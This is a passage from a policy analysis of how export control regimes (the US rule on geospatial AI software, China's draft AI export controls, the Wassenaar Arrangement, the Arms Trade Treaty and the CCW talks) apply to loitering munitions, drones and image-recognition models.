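The United States tried a much narrower entry in January 2020. It covered software specially designed to train a neural network to analyse geospatial imagery, such as satellite pictures. The software had to let users mark examples of an object through a graphical interface, standardise those examples, train a network on them and then find similar objects in new images. Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada. The narrow wording avoided the mistake of 2013 but made the entry easy to get around. For instance, it would not cover the model in Export B, because it applied only to software for training models.

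That control began as a temporary national measure, which the United States extended in 2021 and 2022 while it sought a multilateral one. The changes Wassenaar members announced in December 2025 do not include a matching entry. The two cases suggest that governments can list software, but that broad wording restricts useful research and narrow wording soon fails to cover important products.

### China's draft controls on AI technologies

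China proposed a more general approach on 16 October 2026, with draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the 23 include technologies for models, agents and computing clusters. The controls would apply when a company deploys a restricted model overseas, but not when foreign customers use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and other open-source exports would face a simpler licensing procedure.

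Until China adopts a final list, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A Chinese company that sold the model in Export B as a downloadable file might therefore need approval if the model used one of the 23 technologies. The draft could extend controls to some general-purpose commercial models in this way. Already published models would remain exempt, as they generally are under the Wassenaar lists, so the open-source gap would remain.

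### Russia and the consensus rule

Any new entry on the Wassenaar control lists also needs Russia's agreement. Bromley and Maletta, writing for SIPRI in June 2026, report that Russia has blocked new list items and that several major proposals have failed since 2022. The United States has also reduced its involvement. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings.

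The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists updated entries for lasers, cameras, parachutes and other items, and the removal of some temperature sensors. It does not mention drones or AI. Members can evidently still agree on technical updates, but an entry for autonomous targeting would be far more contentious. The next plenary is due in December 2026.

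Governments have begun to work around the veto. According to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a growing number of states, and the EU, have adopted controls that Wassenaar members had discussed but could not pass. In September 2026 the European Commission added chipmaking equipment and advanced computing chips to the EU list. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the update included additional commitments that EU states had accepted within the Arrangement.

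Individual EU states can also keep their own control lists, which the Commission publishes together. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains that any other member state may then require licences for the same items. One EU government could list targeting software without waiting for Russia to agree, and others could follow. Such a control would not bind suppliers in Türkiye, Israel or China, and it would still need a definition that separates targeting software from ordinary image recognition.

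## The Arms Trade Treaty and the duty to assess risk

The MTCR and the Wassenaar Arrangement classify weapons mainly by what they can do, such as how far they can fly. The Arms Trade Treaty also has technical categories, but these only determine which exports it covers. For each covered export, officials must judge what the buyer might do with the weapon, and refuse the licence if the danger is too great. The treaty does not mention autonomy. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research's *Reviewing the Arms Trade Treaty* (2026) points out that the treaty also bans no specific type of weapon. Officials therefore apply the same test to an autonomous weapon as to a tank or a rifle.

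### What the treaty covers

Article 2 lists eight categories of weapons: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, missiles and their launchers, and small arms and light weapons. The treaty applies to exports, imports, transit and brokering. It does not cover weapons that a state moves abroad for its own use, so an army that takes loitering munitions on a foreign deployment does not need to assess them as an export.

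Article 3 extends the export rules to munitions that the listed weapons fire, launch or deliver. Article 4 extends them to parts and components, but only if the export is "in a form that provides the capability to assemble" a listed weapon. A complete kit for a missile would meet that condition, but a single circuit board probably would not.

Article 5 requires each party to keep a national control list. For the first seven categories, a party's definitions must cover at least as much as the descriptions in the UN Register of Conventional Arms, a voluntary scheme through which governments report their arms imports and exports. The relevant descriptions are those in use when the treaty entered into force in December 2014, so later changes to the Register do not bind the parties. Article 5 also encourages parties to apply the treaty to as many conventional arms as possible.

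### Classifying exports A and B

Export A, the loitering munition, probably counts as a missile. The Register's description covers rockets, ballistic missiles and cruise missiles that can deliver a warhead at least 25 km, and remotely piloted vehicles with the same characteristics. Export A carries a 3 kg warhead over 40 km, and the description sets no minimum warhead size. An exporter would have a weak case for objecting that the description mentions remotely piloted vehicles but not vehicles that pilot themselves, because cruise missiles also steer themselves.

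The description of combat aircraft fits loitering munitions less well. It covers fixed-wing aircraft designed to attack targets with missiles, bombs, guns or other weapons, but a loitering munition is itself the weapon, unlike a Reaper drone, which fires missiles and returns to base. The lack of a crew should not matter. The ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation's *Chair’s Report to CSP12* (2026), a draft from April, records that the United Kingdom told treaty members that experts reviewing the Register had reaffirmed that it includes unmanned systems that meet a category's definition.

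Under the Register's description, a similar munition with a range of 15 km would not be a missile, because the threshold is 25 km. It could still come under Article 3 if a listed aircraft or vehicle launched it. But Article 11, which requires states to prevent diversion to unauthorised users, would not cover it, because that article applies only to weapons in the eight categories. A short-range munition that a soldier launches from a tube might fall outside the treaty altogether, unless the national authority treated it as a light weapon. The Register has a similar gap at sea, where the experts found that it does not cover some smaller unmanned vessels with advanced capabilities.

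The treaty does not cover the quadcopter in Export B. The closest category is attack helicopters, which the Register describes as rotary-wing aircraft designed, equipped or modified to attack targets and fitted with an integrated fire control and aiming system. An unarmed civilian quadcopter has no such system. If the buyer adds an explosive after delivery, nobody transfers the resulting weapon across a border.

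The downloaded recognition model is probably outside the treaty too, because the text does not cover software or technology in its own right. A government could argue that the model is a component under Article 4, although a file alone does not enable anyone to assemble a missile or a combat aircraft, and the armed quadcopter might not be a listed weapon. The same reasoning applies to a model built for military use, although Wassenaar members would license it as military software.

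| Provision | Export A (loitering munition) | Export B: quadcopter | Export B: recognition model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight categories (Article 2) | Probably covered as a missile | Outside | Outside |
| Munitions (Article 3) | Possibly covered, if a listed weapon launches it | Outside | Outside |
| Parts and components (Article 4) | Not relevant to a complete weapon | Outside | Probably outside |

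The treaty covers Export A's targeting software at delivery because the software is part of the weapon. A later download that let a remotely operated version of the weapon choose its own targets would probably not need a new assessment under the treaty, although Wassenaar members would require a license for it.

### Prohibitions and risk assessment

Before authorising a transfer, a party must check it against the absolute prohibitions in Article 6. It must refuse if the transfer would break a UN Security Council arms embargo or the party's obligations under other international agreements. It must also refuse if it knows that the buyer would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes.

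If none of these prohibitions applies, Article 7 requires the exporting state to assess whether the weapons would contribute to peace and security or undermine them. It must also assess whether anyone could use them to commit or facilitate terrorism, organised crime, or serious violations of the laws of war or human rights law. The state then considers measures to reduce these risks. If an "overriding risk" of any of these harms remains, it must refuse the export.

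The treaty does not define "overriding". A government could take it to mean a risk that outweighs the export's benefits for peace and security, or any substantial risk. European Union rules require members to refuse an export when there is a "clear risk". A European official told the treaty's working group that EU governments look at the recipient's past conduct, current conditions and foreseeable developments.

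### Assessing a weapon whose behaviour is hard to predict

These questions mostly concern the buyer's intentions and record. An autonomous weapon adds another risk, because its software might mistake a bus for a troop carrier even if the buyer has a good record and intends to obey the law.

Suppose the maker of Export A has tested it only in open desert, and the buyer, a government with a good record, expects to fight in cities. Article 6 would probably not prevent the sale. The exporting government would have to know that the buyer would commit one of the listed crimes, and being uncertain how the software behaves does not amount to knowing that.

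Article 7 has a lower threshold, because officials need only find that someone could use the weapon to commit a serious violation. The laws of war prohibit indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military target. A single malfunction would not necessarily be a violation, but a commander who launched Export A over a crowded district, knowing that its recognition software was unreliable there, could commit a serious one. The licensing officer therefore needs evidence of how the weapon performs in the conditions where the buyer plans to use it.

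Desert tests do not provide that evidence, and the treaty does not specify what officials should do without it. A cautious officer could treat the lack of city tests as a risk in itself and refuse the sale until the maker supplies them. Another could approve it because no evidence shows that the weapon is likely to fail, or because the buyer would otherwise use unguided artillery. In a November 2026 UN working paper, the United States made the related argument that proper use of autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians.

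Licence conditions could reduce the risk. In September 2026 the UN expert group on autonomous weapons agreed on a list of measures, described in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Under these measures, users should limit the types of target, the duration and the area of an operation, and be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. States should also guard against biased data and operators who trust the machine too much. An exporting government could require the maker to build a geographic limit into the software, test it in a city and train the buyer's operators. But a buyer who can alter the software could remove the limit, so the government would also need to control access to the code.

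Article 7 also encourages parties to reassess an authorisation when they receive new information. This could matter a great deal for software, because an update or a failure in the field can change the risk after the government has issued the licence. Control Arms, a coalition of campaign groups, told the working group in March that open-ended authorisations are inconsistent with this provision, and no delegation responded. Reassessment can stop the remaining shipments, but it cannot recover munitions already delivered.

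Under Article 11, the exporting state must also assess the risk of diversion. Autonomy could increase the harm from a diverted weapon, because an armed group would not need a skilled pilot to guide the weapon to its target. The usual precautions, such as checking the companies involved and requiring end-user certificates, work the same way for autonomous weapons as for others.

### The Philippines' proposal of August 2026

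The Philippines tried to bring autonomy into the treaty's work by proposing text for the outcome document of the annual conference in Geneva. Under its *Proposed Language on Drones, Autonomous Drones, and Emerging Technologies* (2026), states would have recognised that loitering munitions and increasingly autonomous systems may create new challenges for export control. They would also have encouraged one another to share how they apply the treaty to drones, autonomous systems, components and "enabling software and technologies". The proposal also called for cooperation on checking end users, tracing components and preventing diversion.

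The mention of enabling software came close to addressing the gap that Export B exposes. But the paper also stated that considering drones and other new technologies should not "by itself" expand the categories the treaty covers. That assurance presumably made the text easier to accept, and it also meant that governments could have compared their rules on recognition models without any duty to license the models.

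The conference adopted none of this language. The ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026) lists the paper among the documents submitted, but the decisions it records do not mention drones or autonomy. The conference did ask a working group to continue discussing the treaty's scope and national control lists, taking into account the lists of existing regimes. The group will also consider whether a smaller informal group would help.

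At the March meeting, some delegations raised artificial intelligence and the blurred line between civilian and military technology. Others warned against focusing too much on new technologies while small arms and components remained the priority for many states. Control Arms (2026) wants the parties to move from discussion to concrete mechanisms for closing gaps in the eight categories. UNIDIR notes that the treaty already requires the annual conference to review developments in conventional arms, but no mechanism currently does this. A proposal for an informal group on control lists dates back five years.

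### What an amendment would take

The parties could add autonomous weapons or software to the treaty by amending it under Article 20. The conference may consider amendments only every three years, and a majority of the parties, currently 60 of 118, must first support considering the proposal. It must then try to reach consensus. If it fails, three-quarters of the parties present and voting can adopt the amendment. In 2026, 91 parties took part, so 69 votes would have been enough if all of them had voted.

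A single state therefore cannot block an amendment the way Russia can block a new entry on the Wassenaar lists. However, an amendment takes effect only after a majority of the parties have formally accepted it, and it binds only those that accept it, so China could vote against a new category and not be bound by it.

Parties that want to act sooner can use Article 5 to add autonomous weapons and targeting software to their national lists and apply the treaty's risk assessment to them. UNIDIR also suggests a review conference, which could examine, without amending the treaty, whether it needs to adapt.

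### How a ban agreed elsewhere could stop exports

Article 6 of the ATT prohibits transfers that would violate a party's obligations under other agreements, so a new treaty against some autonomous weapons could also restrict exports under the ATT. If a future treaty banned the transfer of autonomous weapons that target people, a state that belonged to both treaties would have to refuse to export such weapons, however trustworthy the buyer.

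Such a state would already be breaking the new treaty if it approved the export. The ATT would add a duty to enforce the ban through a national licensing system, including for brokers and transit. The 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons is a precedent for a ban on transfers, since it forbids states to supply these weapons to anyone. If a new treaty banned only the use of a weapon, the link to Article 6 would be less certain, but Article 7 would still require exporting states to consider the likelihood of unlawful use.

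That 1995 protocol belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states hold the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Its review conference ended early on 21 November 2026. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The conference instructed the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and to report in 2028. The group's previous mandate was only to formulate elements of an instrument.

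According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), the draft still proposed at around 2 a.m. to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and both were gone by 3:30 a.m. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty.

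The expert group must now recommend whether states should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. The United States wants a voluntary instrument, which would not trigger Article 6 of the ATT because that article refers to obligations under international agreements. The expert group has also not agreed on what to prohibit, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) noted, according to 日本時事新聞. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour users cannot predict. A ban on unpredictable weapons would make cases like the desert-tested munition clearer for licensing officers, provided that states agreed on how to measure predictability.

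The consensus rule lets any of the Convention's 128 parties block a protocol in 2028. Some observers and former military officials therefore want states to consider a process outside the Convention. A treaty negotiated that way could also trigger Article 6, but only for states that joined it. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states voted for a resolution urging negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus, none of which is a party to the ATT, voted against it. China, which is a party, abstained.

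### Parties, control lists and enforcement

The treaty binds China, a major drone exporter, but not Russia or the United States, which gave notice in July 2019 that it would not join. If Export A came from Russia or the United States, the treaty would not require that government to assess it.

National rules among the parties also vary. The working group found that many parties still lack a comprehensive control list. Older laws on firearms and explosives may cover part of their trade, but these laws are less likely to cover self-guided munitions, which customs officers may also have trouble identifying. Control Arms counts only 53 parties that regulate parts and components, most of them members of the EU or the Wassenaar Arrangement. The treaty's duty on components therefore has the least practical effect in countries that have no other export control regime.

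No international body can overturn a government's risk assessment. Outsiders also struggle to judge whether governments apply the test seriously. Control Arms found that, ten months after the deadline for 2024 annual reports, 68 per cent of the parties had submitted theirs, and governments had withheld 31 per cent of the reports from the public. Campaigners want governments to disclose more about which exports they approve and refuse, but UNIDIR notes that some parties regard such information as sensitive.
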